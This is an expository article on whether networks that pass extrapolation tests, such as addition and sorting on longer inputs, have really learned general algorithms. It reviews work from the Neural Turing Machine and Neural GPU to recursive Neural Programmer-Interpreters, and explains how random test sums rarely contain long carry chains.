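# Extrapolation tests as evidence that a neural network has learned a general algorithm

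## What an extrapolation test is and what it is meant to show

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network's answers fit the correct answers in a set of examples. Because nobody writes the procedure the network follows, it can be very accurate while its makers have little idea what that procedure is. One way to investigate is an extrapolation test, in which researchers try the network on inputs outside the range of its training, such as longer, larger or newly combined ones. They often take success as a sign that the network has learned the general procedure for the task.

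Addition is a common example. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained each network for one day on a single graphics processor, using 20 million sums of numbers with at most 20 digits. The best of these networks reached 99% accuracy on sums of 100-digit numbers. Whether this score shows that they had learned to add depends on what else could have produced it.

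A general algorithm is a finite procedure that gives the right answer on every input of the task, whatever its size. Column addition, as taught in school, is an example. Working from right to left, it adds the two digits in each column and any carry, writes the last digit of the result, and carries the rest to the next column, until no digits or carry remain. The same few steps work for numbers with a million digits. A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer on some inputs and fails on others. Its coverage is the set of inputs on which it is right. The simplest heuristic is a lookup table, which stores the answers to particular inputs and gives no answer for any others.

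Neural networks are usually tested on fresh inputs from the same range as the training examples. For addition of numbers with up to 20 digits, such a test catches a network that has only memorised whole sums. There are about 10^40 possible pairs, so a table of 20 million sums would fail on nearly every fresh one. With numbers of up to two digits, the test can miss even this kind of memorisation, because there are only 10,000 pairs and the training set can contain them all. The 20-digit test would also miss a network that had memorised twenty small tables, one for each column, listing the results for two digits with or without a carry. Each table needs 200 entries, for a total of 4,000. This network would get every sum in the training range right but would have no entries for a twenty-first column. No test inside the training range could distinguish it from a network that had learned column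 addition.

Real networks that perform equally well within the training range can differ widely beyond it. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained ten networks on the same sums of up to 40 digits, in the same order. The networks differed only in their seed, the random number that sets a network's starting weights. All ten were perfect within the training range. McLeish and colleagues summarize the results on longer sums as ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

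### The networks

The networks discussed here mostly process sequences of tokens, which are units of input such as single digits, words or parts of words. They are trained by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats this many thousands of times. An algorithm and a heuristic that fit the training examples equally well have the same error. Which one the network learns depends on its design, the data and, as the ten addition networks show, the seed.

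A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and keeps a state, a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates at each token with the same weights. It can therefore run on inputs of any length, but any information it keeps from earlier tokens has to fit into the state. If the network is adding two numbers whose digits arrive in pairs, units first, the state only has to hold the carry.

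The transformer, the design behind most large language models, processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. In each layer, tokens exchange information through attention. The network scores each pair of tokens, converts each token's scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix the information the token receives. In decoder-only transformers, the usual kind for generating text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Because the number of layers is fixed and does not grow with the input, a transformer can perform only a limited number of successive operations before it produces a token. A longer calculation needs written steps, which are intermediate results that the model outputs before its answer and can then use as input.

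Attention on its own ignores order, so a transformer usually needs a positional encoding, a signal that tells it where each symbol stands in the input. The choice of encoding, or of none, can decide whether a network passes an extrapolation test. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compares the main options. An absolute encoding attaches a different vector to each position. If the network learns these vectors in training, it has none for positions that didn't occur there. A relative encoding uses the distance between tokens. In its simplest form, it adds a term to the attention score, which becomes q·k + b(i − j), where q and k are vectors that the network computes from the tokens at positions i and j, and b depends only on how far apart they are. With no encoding, a decoder-only transformer can still recover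 positions, because the first token can draw only on itself, the second on two tokens, and the third on three. Relative encodings are the industry standard, according to Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, though some recent models, such as Kimi K3, drop the encoding in layers that attend to the whole input.

### Ways of leaving the training range

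Most tests use longer inputs. Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training, such as 100-digit sums after training on 20-digit ones. Testing on larger values is a separate test, although longer inputs often contain larger values too. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, where a transformer was given two numbers and had to count from the first to the second. The numbers ranged from 0 to 155, but no training list was longer than 50. The trained network produced lists of 100 numbers almost perfectly. This tested only length, because the numbers stayed within the training range, and testing larger values would have required lists that ran past 155.

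A test can also recombine familiar parts. In SCAN, a dataset of simple commands, the network must translate phrases such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. If the training examples include "walk twice" and "jump" but never "jump twice", the test phrase "jump twice" is a new combination of familiar words, even though it is no longer than "walk twice".

Finally, a test can use inputs of a familiar size but an unusual kind. In sums of random numbers, a carry rarely passes through many columns, so Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also built sums like 381 + 619, in which one carry runs through every column. A heuristic that handles only short carries would score well on random sums of any length but fail on these.

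Longer inputs change several things at once. The procedure needs more steps, tokens appear in positions the network has never seen, and tokens that belong together may be further apart. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, argue that the task alone therefore cannot explain failure on longer inputs. They kept the input at 256 tokens and asked transformers to copy a run of ten tokens after a delay. The delays were between 15 and 25 tokens in training and outside that range in the test. The transformers had seen every position in training, so the loss of accuracy at new delays had to come from the distances. The loss varied with the positional encoding.

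### The inference

Several papers describe length generalization as a test of what a model has learned. In the conference version of their paper, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) call it "a proxy for whether the model has learned the correct problem-solving strategy". *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) calls it a natural test of whether a model has robustly learned the underlying patterns. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) report the common view that it distinguishes an algorithm from heuristics that depend on length.

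A proxy is only as good as its connection with the thing it stands for, and a comparison of likelihoods makes that connection explicit. The philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, as *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases it, holds that data support one hypothesis over another whenever the first makes the data more probable than the second does. Let A be the hypothesis that the network has learned a general algorithm, and H the hypothesis that it has learned a heuristic. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds between them as follows:

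odds of A against H after a pass = odds before × P(pass | A) / P(pass | H)

For a failure, the ratio is P(fail | A) / P(fail | H).

Passing an extrapolation test is evidence that a network has learned the algorithm only to the extent that a network using a heuristic would have failed. Suppose a network with the algorithm would pass 90% of the time, and a network with a heuristic 1% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the algorithm by 90, and a failure divides them by about 10. Now suppose the likely heuristics also cover the test inputs, so that a network using one would pass 90% of the time too. In that case, even a perfect score leaves the odds unchanged.

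Failing an extrapolation test is evidence against a network having learned the algorithm only to the extent that a network with the algorithm would have passed. Suppose the test uses positions for which the network has hardly any usable encoding, so that it would pass only one time in twenty with the algorithm and one time in two thousand with a heuristic. A failure would then lower the odds that the network has learned the algorithm by only about 5%, because it was likely either way, while a pass would multiply those odds by 100.

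P(pass | H) is hard to estimate because H covers every heuristic that training might have produced, including those nobody has thought of. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites a growing body of evidence that language models often rely on brittle shortcuts instead of general algorithms. The training data also affect whether a network learns a shortcut. When Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained their counting networks on lists of a single length, the networks did not generalize to other lengths at all, and they suggest that varied lengths keep shortcut programs from fitting the data. Hacking later objected that the size of the ratio does not measure the same degree of evidence in every application, a flaw that *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* describes as curable. It seems safest to use the ratio to judge the direction of the evidence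 and to make comparisons within one experiment, but not to rank unrelated experiments.

### Scoring and compounding error

Whether a network passes also depends on how the experimenters score its answers. Most use exact-match accuracy, the share of test inputs on which every symbol of the answer is right, so a 100-digit sum with one wrong digit counts as wrong.

This is a reasonable standard for arithmetic, but it makes long answers much harder to get right than short ones, even for a network that does the same thing at every digit. If each digit is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^n for n digits. At 99.9% accuracy per digit, exact-match accuracy is 98% at 20 digits, about 90% at 100 and 37% at 1,000. It drops below one half at 693 digits. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the network had no procedure for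 answers longer than a few hundred digits, when it was using the same procedure, with the same error rate per digit, at every length.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula, which assumes that accuracy per step stays constant, errors are independent, and the model never corrects itself. They then tested language models on a task that needed no planning. The models had a list of words with a number for each, received one word per turn, and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet the accuracy of even the best model in that experiment fell below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues caution against mistaking errors of execution for an inability to reason. They also found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models make more mistakes when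 their context contains their earlier ones. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and it overestimated how well these models would do on long tasks.

One remedy is to score each symbol separately while supplying the correct earlier symbols, so that one mistake cannot cause the next. Nevermann and Gros chose this method for that reason. Another is to examine the wrong answers. If a network gets each digit right 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent, about 95% of its wrong 100-digit answers will have exactly one wrong digit. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their best type of network, over 90% of the errors were single-digit mistakes, excluding two runs with almost no right answers. Networks with other positional encodings failed more systematically, losing track of where the sum began or ended and stopping too early. Exact-match accuracy counts both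 kinds of answer as wrong, but only the single-digit errors look like addition with occasional slips.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive science has long had terms for this difficulty. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes them from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the internal rules a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use them. English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" and get lost in sentences with several nested clauses, even though they know the grammar, because their attention and memory are limited. If the same speakers fail to understand Mandarin, it is because they don't know the language. Firestone argues that comparisons between humans and machines have neglected this difference, and that a fair comparison has to allow for the constraints on each side.

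Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without reference to human knowledge. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. On their account, a giant table of memorised sums does not count as competence at addition, but a general algorithm does, even one that no human uses. They object that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost only to discount successes, and they describe several things that can hide a competence. The test may require an unrelated skill. The model may have too little room for computation, as when it must answer without written steps. A second mechanism may also interfere. In one network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), a general solution had already formed while memorised answers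 were still lowering the test score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that neither success nor failure on a single test proves whether a system has a capacity.

If "ideal conditions" can mean anything, any failure can be excused, and the claim that a network has learned an algorithm becomes impossible to refute. Some allowance is unavoidable, since Zhou, Bradley and colleagues think a trained transformer is unlikely to match the correct algorithm on all possible inputs, given limited numerical precision and noise in training, and hope instead for a strong approximation. But the allowance has to be for a specific constraint, and it is most useful when someone can remove that constraint and repeat the test.

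Firestone gives the example of Nim, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but they also lack the vocal tract for speech, so their failure to speak is weak evidence about their capacity for language. Researchers therefore taught Nim sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. This failure was much better evidence, because an animal with the capacity could now have shown it. The corresponding step for a network is to give it usable positions or room to write out steps, then test it again on the longer inputs.

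## Copying, sorting and adding in the first program-learning networks

Between 2014 and 2017, several groups tried to train neural networks to carry out simple procedures, such as copying a list, sorting it or adding two numbers. They came to treat inputs longer than those used in training as the proper test of whether a network had learned the procedure. Most built on the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in its state and for how long.

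### High accuracy without an extrapolation test

In *Learning to Execute* (October 2014), Zaremba and Sutskever trained an LSTM with about 2.5 million weights to read short Python programs one character at a time and write what they would print. The programs could contain arithmetic, variables, if-statements and simple loops. They also trained the network on plain addition. By mixing easy and hard sums in training, they reached 99% accuracy on pairs of 9-digit numbers. This is the share of symbols the network got right when given the correct earlier symbols, so it corresponds to getting about nine in ten whole sums right.

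In the paper's "Critique" section, Zaremba and Sutskever describe how a network could score well without having learned to add. It could add each column and ignore the carries, or it could memorise all sums of two-digit numbers and work through longer numbers two digits at a time. They did not know how much their network relied on memorisation. To find out, they would have needed test data very different from the training data, but theirs came from the same distribution.

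On random numbers, the first of those two heuristics gets little more than half the digits right and the second about three quarters, so neither would reach 99%. But a slightly better heuristic would. Suppose a network works out the carry into each column by looking only at the two columns to its right. It makes a mistake only if both columns add up to exactly 9 and a carry reaches them from further right. The chance of this is about 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/2, or one in 200, so the heuristic gets 99.5% of digits right. Only sums with long carry chains, in which one carry passes through many neighbouring columns, would expose it. The Neural GPU, another network of this period, later made errors on such sums.

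### The Neural Turing Machine

In the same month, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka made extrapolation the criterion of success in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014). They wanted their network to solve problems by learning compact internal programs, and they called generalising well beyond the training range the "hallmark" of such solutions.

A Neural Turing Machine has two parts. The memory is a table with 128 rows, called locations, each holding a list of 20 numbers. The controller is a neural network, either an LSTM or a simpler network with no state of its own, which receives the input, produces the output, and reads from and writes to the memory. An ordinary computer reads one location at a time. Gradient descent cannot easily train a network to make such all-or-nothing choices, because it works by small changes. The Neural Turing Machine therefore reads from every location at once, in different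 proportions. The controller gives each location i a weight w(i), the weights add up to one, and the result of reading is the weighted average

r = Σ w(i) M(i)

where M(i) is the content of location i. If one weight is close to one, this is almost the same as reading a single location. Writing uses weights in the same way, first to erase part of each location's content and then to add something new.

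The controller can direct the weights by content or by position. To search by content, it produces a list of numbers and gives the most weight to locations that hold something similar. To move by position, it shifts the previous step's weights, usually by one place. Shifting tends to blur the weights across neighboring locations. If each shift moved 80% of the weight to the intended place and 10% to each side, the weight would be spread over a dozen or more locations after 100 steps. The controller can therefore sharpen the weights after each shift. Graves and colleagues expected the network to lose precision on long sequences without this step.

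In the copying task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit patterns, then an end marker, and had to reproduce the whole sequence from memory. The training sequences had between 1 and 20 patterns. An LSTM without the external memory also learned to copy these almost perfectly, though more slowly. It soon failed on longer sequences, and reproduced fewer patterns before going wrong as the length increased. The Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 patterns with very few mistakes. At 120, it made a few small errors and one large one, outputting a single pattern twice and so pushing all the later patterns one place back. Exact-match accuracy would count this output as a failure, and a position-by-position comparison would count most of the patterns after the repeat as wrong, even though the output looks as if it came from a copying procedure that made one large mistake.

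As well as checking the outputs, Graves and colleagues recorded where the network wrote and read at each step. They found that its read and write weights were sharply focused on one location at a time. During the input, the network wrote each pattern to a location and moved on to the next. After the end marker, it jumped back to the first location and read the same locations in the same order. They summarised this as a short program much like one a human programmer would write. The memory record is better evidence of a general algorithm than the score, because it shows a procedure in which no step depends on the length of the sequence.

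A sequence of more than 128 patterns fills the memory, and the network begins to overwrite the earliest ones. This failure is not evidence against the procedure, because the number of weights does not depend on the number of memory locations. An experimenter could in principle enlarge the memory and run the test again.

In a second task, the network had to copy a sequence a given number of times and then emit an end marker. It was trained on sequences of length up to ten, with up to ten copies. It handled longer sequences almost perfectly. When it had to make more copies, it kept copying fairly accurately but lost count, and it emitted the end marker after every copy beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues suspected that the input format caused the failure, because it represented the number of copies by the size of a single signal. The network seems to have learned a general procedure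 for copying but only a heuristic for counting the copies, so a test of length alone would have missed the weakness.

Aleš (2016) noted in *Neural Turing Machines*, a follow-up on the same tasks, that the design was hard to train. After improvements, Aleš reported highly accurate copies at six times the training length.

### Networks with stacks

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, gave a recurrent network a simpler memory, a stack. A stack is a pile of values in which only the top one is accessible. A push adds a value to the top, and a pop removes the top value. As in the Neural Turing Machine, the operations are soft, so the network can do 90% of a push and 10% of a pop.

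One of Joulin and Mikolov's tasks was to predict sequences in which a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's. The runs had fewer than 20 symbols in training and up to 60 in the test. The score was the share of lengths the network handled correctly, so a network that had mastered only the training lengths would get about a third. Plain recurrent networks scored no higher than that on any of five such counting tasks, while LSTMs scored between 68% and 100%. The stack network scored 100% on four tasks and 43% on the fifth. When they rounded its soft operations to full pushes and pops at test time, the fifth score rose to 100%. The network had learned a rule that worked, but small imprecisions in the soft operations had built up over long sequences and caused it to fail.

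Joulin and Mikolov also trained stack networks to add binary numbers. The two numbers together had fewer than 20 digits in training and up to 60 in the test. Results varied from run to run, and some networks overfitted. In one network that generalised, they could work out what the stacks were for. One stack held the first number, another held the second, and a third switched between two values to record whether there was a carry.

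### Training on every step

All these networks learned from inputs and correct outputs, or from finished sequences. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, November 2015) used richer training data in the form of execution traces, which record every step of a procedure as it runs on an example.

The Neural Programmer-Interpreter consists of an LSTM, a store of learned programs, and a scratch pad with movable pointers. At each step, the LSTM receives the current program and the symbols at the pointers, then decides which program to call next, which arguments to pass to it, and whether the current program is finished. The lowest-level programs move a pointer or write a symbol. When one program calls another, the system saves the LSTM's state and starts the new program with a blank one. It restores the saved state when the call ends.

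Reed and de Freitas regarded the ability to run a program on inputs of new sizes as a strong sign that a network had learned it well. They tested their network, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, on bubble sort, a method that sweeps through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. After training on 1,216 traces of sorting lists of 2 to 20 numbers, it could sort lists of up to about 60. An ordinary LSTM trained on the same number of examples failed on lists longer than 25. On lists of 60 or more, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter's pointers began to take the wrong number of steps in a sweep. The scratch pad signalled when a pointer had reached the end of the list, so a network that relied on this signal would not have had to count steps.

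After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, Reed and de Freitas's network got every test sum right, up to 3,000 digits, the longest they tried. But an ordinary LSTM trained without any traces also added correctly up to just over 2,000 digits, although it needed twice as many examples. It received the digits in pairs, units first, and wrote each digit of the answer immediately after reading the matching pair. Another LSTM, which had to read both numbers before answering, barely got beyond five digits. Reed and de Freitas concluded that it matters greatly whether each step needs only nearby information. Much of the success at addition may therefore have come from how they laid out the problem.

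### Recursion

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) suspected that such networks had learned to depend on irrelevant features of their training examples, especially their length. In the original bubble sort, a whole sweep happens within one call. The LSTM's state carries over from step to step, so it can reflect how many steps have passed. With a longer list, the state enters a range that never occurred in training.

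To fix this, Cai and colleagues used recursion, in which a program does one small part of a task and then calls itself on the rest. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter already reset its state at every call, so they could keep its design and change only the training traces. In the original traces for addition, a single call to the program ADD loops through all the columns, while in the new ones ADD handles one column and then calls itself.

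One of their training examples is 109 + 101. The scratch pad has a row for each number, one for carries and one for the answer, and each row has a pointer at its rightmost column. The computation runs as follows:

1. ADD starts with a blank state. The pointers show 9 and 1. It calls a program that writes 0 in the answer row and puts a 1 in the carry row, one column to the left.
2. ADD moves all four pointers one column to the left and calls ADD.
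3. The new call also starts with a blank state. All that remains of the units column is the 1 in the carry row. The pointers show 0, 0 and the carry, so the network writes 1, moves left and calls ADD.
4. The pointers show 1 and 1. The network writes 2, moves left and calls ADD.
5. The pointers are now past the ends of both numbers and there is no carry. This call stops, and the earlier calls end in turn. The answer is 210.

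With numbers of 5,000 digits, there would be more calls, but each would be as short as these.

### Proof by a finite set of checks

Each call is short and starts from the same state, so every possible call can be checked. During one call to ADD, the pointers visit only two neighbouring columns, which can contain only digits, carries and end markers. The LSTM can therefore receive only finitely many sequences of symbols in one call. With fixed weights, an LSTM that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs always gives the same outputs. If it responds correctly to each possible sequence once, it will do so whenever that sequence comes up, in a sum of any length.

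The rest is a proof by induction. In the base case, nothing is left to add and the network has to stop. In the reduction step, it has to process one column correctly, move left and call ADD on a problem that is one column shorter. If the network does both correctly, it can add one-column numbers, therefore two-column numbers, and so on for numbers of any length.

For addition, Cai and colleagues needed 20,181 test sums to cover every case, assuming that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. The trained network produced the correct trace for all of them. The total matches a simple count. Two neighbouring columns can hold 10,000 combinations of digits, each with or without an incoming carry, which makes 20,000 cases. The other 181 would be the 100 sums of single digits and the 81 pairs of nonzero leading digits that receive a carry.

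The original version of the program cannot be checked this way because its state persists through the whole sum, so each additional column produces sequences that no shorter sum contains.

Cai and colleagues studied addition, bubble sort, quicksort and topological sort. Quicksort repeatedly splits a list into smaller and larger values, and topological sort orders the points of a network so that every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one. For bubble sort, they could complete the proof only for a variant in which the LSTM receives the result of each comparison instead of the two numbers.

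| Task | Training traces | Original version | Recursive version | Inputs checked for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | all correct, up to 5,000 digits | all correct, up to 5,000 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Bubble sort | 100, up to 2 numbers | 6.7% at 3 numbers, 0% at 8 | 100% up to 90 numbers | none |
| Bubble sort, variant | 3, with 6 or 7 numbers | 6.7% at 8 numbers, 0% at 9 | 100% up to 70 numbers | 1 list of 10 numbers |
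| Topological sort | 6, with 5 or 7 points | all correct, up to 120 points | all correct, up to 120 points | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4, with 5 numbers | 73% at 11 numbers, 0% at 70 | 100% up to 70 numbers | 1 list of 10 numbers |

In the sorting tasks, the recursive and original versions perform clearly differently on longer inputs. In addition and topological sort, both versions passed every test, and they differ only in that the recursive one has been proved correct at every length. The original may also be correct at every length, but nobody has a way to prove it. Cai and colleagues did find a difference in topological sort when they reduced the training data. After training on a single trace, from a graph of five points, the recursive network was right on every graph tried, up to 70 points, while the original was right on only 6.7% even of five-point graphs.

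It helps to use recursion wherever a program repeats something. Bubble sort does so in three places. With recursion in only one of them, accuracy was 23% on lists of three numbers and 0% on lists of eight.

### What the traces give away

A single list of ten numbers is enough to verify quicksort because the LSTM receives very little information. Apart from the current program and its settings, its only input is four yes-or-no facts, such as whether one number is at most as large as another and whether a pointer has reached the end of its range. The surrounding software makes the comparisons. Sorting that list produces every combination of facts that can arise. In an earlier version of quicksort, the LSTM needed more facts and more subprograms. It generalised just as well in practice, but the added complexity made it harder to work out which cases to check, so Cai and colleagues changed the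 algorithm.

The larger limitation is that the training traces specify the algorithm: which subprograms it has, when each one runs and where it calls itself. Whoever writes the traces must therefore already know the algorithm. The proof establishes that the network correctly executes a procedure it was given, but it is no evidence that a network could discover one. Kant's 2018 survey, *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, called this kind of training a significant hurdle if the goal is to learn tasks that people do not know how to do efficiently. Cai and colleagues acknowledged that their method depends on such traces and hoped to train later networks on partial or non-recursive ones.

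After training on 200 addition traces, the network behaved correctly on 20,181 sums, most of which were not in its training data. It had therefore generalised, but only over a finite set of short steps. The recursive structure that Cai and colleagues supplied extends this generalisation to sums of every length.

Training a network on a procedure's steps does not always make it follow them. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) examined a standard network trained on both the steps and the results of insertion sort, which builds up a sorted list one item at a time. They converted the network's internal values into an answer partway through, which the network normally does only at the end. After four steps, the answer was fully sorted for 32 of 64 lists, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on every one. The network had learned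 a shortcut to the answer and largely did not follow the steps.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that could keep only a few predefined states between steps. Trained on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 128. They had to build in much of the algorithm, including the comparisons and the role each item could play. They also had to train one part of the network directly to recognise when an item had reached its place. Without that training, the network sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16. Their design was inspired by *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), in which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also used predefined states and step-by-step training, and could prove their networks correct on any input.

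More recent work has obtained proofs from training data that reveals less of the program. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained networks that move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data showed what an expert program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state or its division into subprograms, so the network had to learn what to remember. From 250 examples of decimal addition with at most three digits, some networks learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. They made no errors in the roughly 50 million steps needed to add two numbers of that length made up entirely of nines. The examples still followed the school method, so the researchers supplied the algorithm's reads, writes and moves.

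Papazov and colleagues then grouped the internal values of trained networks into a small number of states. This gave a simple machine for each network, which they proved adds correctly at every length. The proof also covers the network only if its internal values keep falling into the same groups however long the computation lasts. Their experiments support this assumption but do not prove it. The recursive networks of 2017 did not need this assumption, because every call began with a blank state and small deviations could not build up.

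## The Neural GPU: correct on long random numbers, wrong on long carries

Kaiser and Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015). It learned long addition and multiplication from problems and answers alone, without the step-by-step traces used to train the recursive networks of 2017. They trained it on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and found no errors on numbers of up to 2,000 bits, about the longest their implementation could handle. As the title indicates, they took this as evidence that the network had learned an algorithm. A year later, Sutskever co-wrote a paper showing that such networks fail on sums with long carries, which random test numbers almost never contain.

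### One local rule, applied many times

The Neural GPU works on a grid of cells that is four cells wide and as long as the input. Each cell holds 24 numbers. The input symbols go into the cells along one edge, one symbol per cell, and all the other cells start at zero. At every step, each cell changes according to its own contents and those of its immediate neighbours. The rule for the change is the same everywhere on the grid, which makes it a convolution. For each number in a cell, the rule computes a candidate value and a gate u between 0 and 1, and then sets

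new value = u × old value + (1 − u) × candidate

A gate near one preserves the old value, and a gate near zero replaces it. The network applies two such rules in sequence. For an input of n symbols, it repeats the pair n times, then reads the answer from the edge where the input started. It has about 30,000 weights, however long the input is.

Kaiser and Sutskever compare the Neural GPU to a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that all follow one local rule. Some cellular automata can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n, because the cells all work at once. With n cells and n steps, total computation grows with the square of the input length, as it does in school multiplication. A recurrent network of fixed size that reads its input once takes only n steps, so its total computation grows only in proportion to n.

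The network received the two numbers one after the other, lowest bit first, so it had to combine bits that were as far apart as the numbers were long. For each task, Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 Neural GPUs with different settings and seeds and reported the best. They also trained Joulin and Mikolov's stack network 729 times, and the best version got 88% of 100-bit sums completely right but no 200-bit sums. An LSTM with attention got 73% right at 25 bits and none at 100. Usually only a few of the 729 Neural GPUs made no errors at 2,000 bits, though many more worked at 40 or even 200.

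### Failures on long carries

In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), Price, Zaremba and Sutskever trained Neural GPUs on decimal as well as binary arithmetic. Their addition networks had an exact-match accuracy above 99% on random numbers much longer than those in training. On sums with long carry chains, the binary networks typically failed when a carry had to go further than about 20 columns, and most of the decimal ones stopped working reliably after six.

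Adding sums with long carries to the training data extended the heuristic little beyond the carry lengths seen in training. The training numbers had 20 digits, so they could contain carries of length 20 at most. After this training, the networks usually got carries of length 20 right, but not carries of length 30, even though they had generalised to longer numbers.

The Neural GPU fails on long carries even though it has enough steps to complete them. Two 100-digit numbers and a plus sign make 201 symbols, so the network applies its pair of rules 201 times. Each rule can move information one cell along the grid, so information can travel 402 cells in all. That is enough to bring together matching digits from 101 cells apart and then take a carry through 100 columns.

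### How often random sums contain a long carry

A column starts a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more. This is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so the probability is 0.45. A column passes on a carry from its neighbour, without starting one itself, only if its digits add up to exactly 9. Ten pairs do, so the probability is 0.1. A random 100-digit sum therefore contains, on average, about

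100 × 0.45 × 0.1^k

carries that travel through at least k further columns. For k = 6, this is 0.000045. A test of 10,000 random sums would contain 0.45 such carries on average, and more often than not it would contain none.

The same formula gives the score of a hypothetical network whose only error is losing every carry after a fixed number of further columns. The table shows the approximate share of random sums this network would get completely right.

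| Carry lost after | 100 digits | 1,000 digits | 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 column | 64% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 columns | 96% | 64% | 1% |
| 3 columns | 99.6% | 96% | 64% |
| 6 columns | 99.9996% | 99.996% | 99.96% |

To get 99% of random 100-digit sums right, a network only has to take carries through three columns beyond the one where they start. Longer numbers make the test harder very slowly, because each column added to a carry chain makes it ten times rarer, so the numbers have to be ten times longer to contain it as often.

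Mathematicians worked this out for computer hardware long before anyone tested neural networks on it. Grübel and Reimers (2001), in *On the Number of Iterations Required by von Neumann Addition*, analysed a method that adds every column separately, then adds in the resulting carries, repeating until none remain. The number of rounds depends on the longest carry chain. In the worst case, the number of rounds is about as large as the number of digits, but for random numbers it grows only as the logarithm of the number of digits. A formula by Donald Knuth, which Grübel and Reimers quote, implies that the longest carry in a random 100-digit sum travels through 1.4 further columns on average. The average rises to 2.4 at 1,000 digits and reaches six at about four million.

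In binary, a column starts a carry with probability 1/4 and passes one on with probability 1/2, so chains are longer. Even so, the longest carry in a random 2,000-bit sum passes through only about nine further columns on average, which would fit easily in a 20-bit number. Only about one such sum in 2,100 contains a carry that passes through 20 or more. Kaiser and Sutskever tested on numbers a hundred times longer than those in training, but nearly all the carries were short enough to fit in the training numbers. A network that failed on every carry longer than 20 columns could easily have scored perfectly.

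Random training sets also contain few long carries. Kaiser and Sutskever used 10,000 random examples of each length. A decimal training set of that size, with numbers of up to 20 digits, would contain about five carries that travel through five or more further columns, and probably none that travel through six. Training would therefore have produced almost no errors on longer carries for gradient descent to correct. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tests transformers on a separate set of difficult carries.

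Long carries may still be common in practice. Yuen (1974), in *Comment on "Some New Results on Average Worst Case Carry"*, warned engineers against concluding that most carries are short, since the analysis assumed evenly distributed numbers. Most integers in real computations are small, and computers often store small negative integers with a long string of leading 1s. Adding a positive number to such an integer can set off a carry through the whole string.

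### The same network with 1,121 seeds

Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds. For each seed, they measured the carry length at which the network began to get more than half of the sums wrong. According to the published code, *neural-gpu*, by Kaiser and Price, the networks in such tests had 128 numbers per cell instead of the original 24, and trained for 100,000 steps.

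For 94% of the networks, the limit was between 7 and 9 digits. Almost all the others, 5.5% of the total, reached at least 33. About 1% reached 52, and the best one reached 112. From how the number of networks fell at higher limits, Price and colleagues estimated very roughly that it would take 200 million attempts to find one that could carry through 1,000 digits.

Hardly any networks had a limit between 9 and 33, which suggests that training produced two different kinds of solution. The common kind failed at about the length where random training data run out of examples. The rare kind handled carries longer than any that 20-digit numbers can contain, so its success cannot come from having seen carries of that length. It also shows that the design allows long carries. These better networks may have eventually failed because they had learned a heuristic that covers more cases, or because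 they had learned the right rule but executed it with small errors that built up from column to column. Rounding the cells' values at every step, as Joulin and Mikolov did with their stack network, would have been one way to tell these explanations apart.

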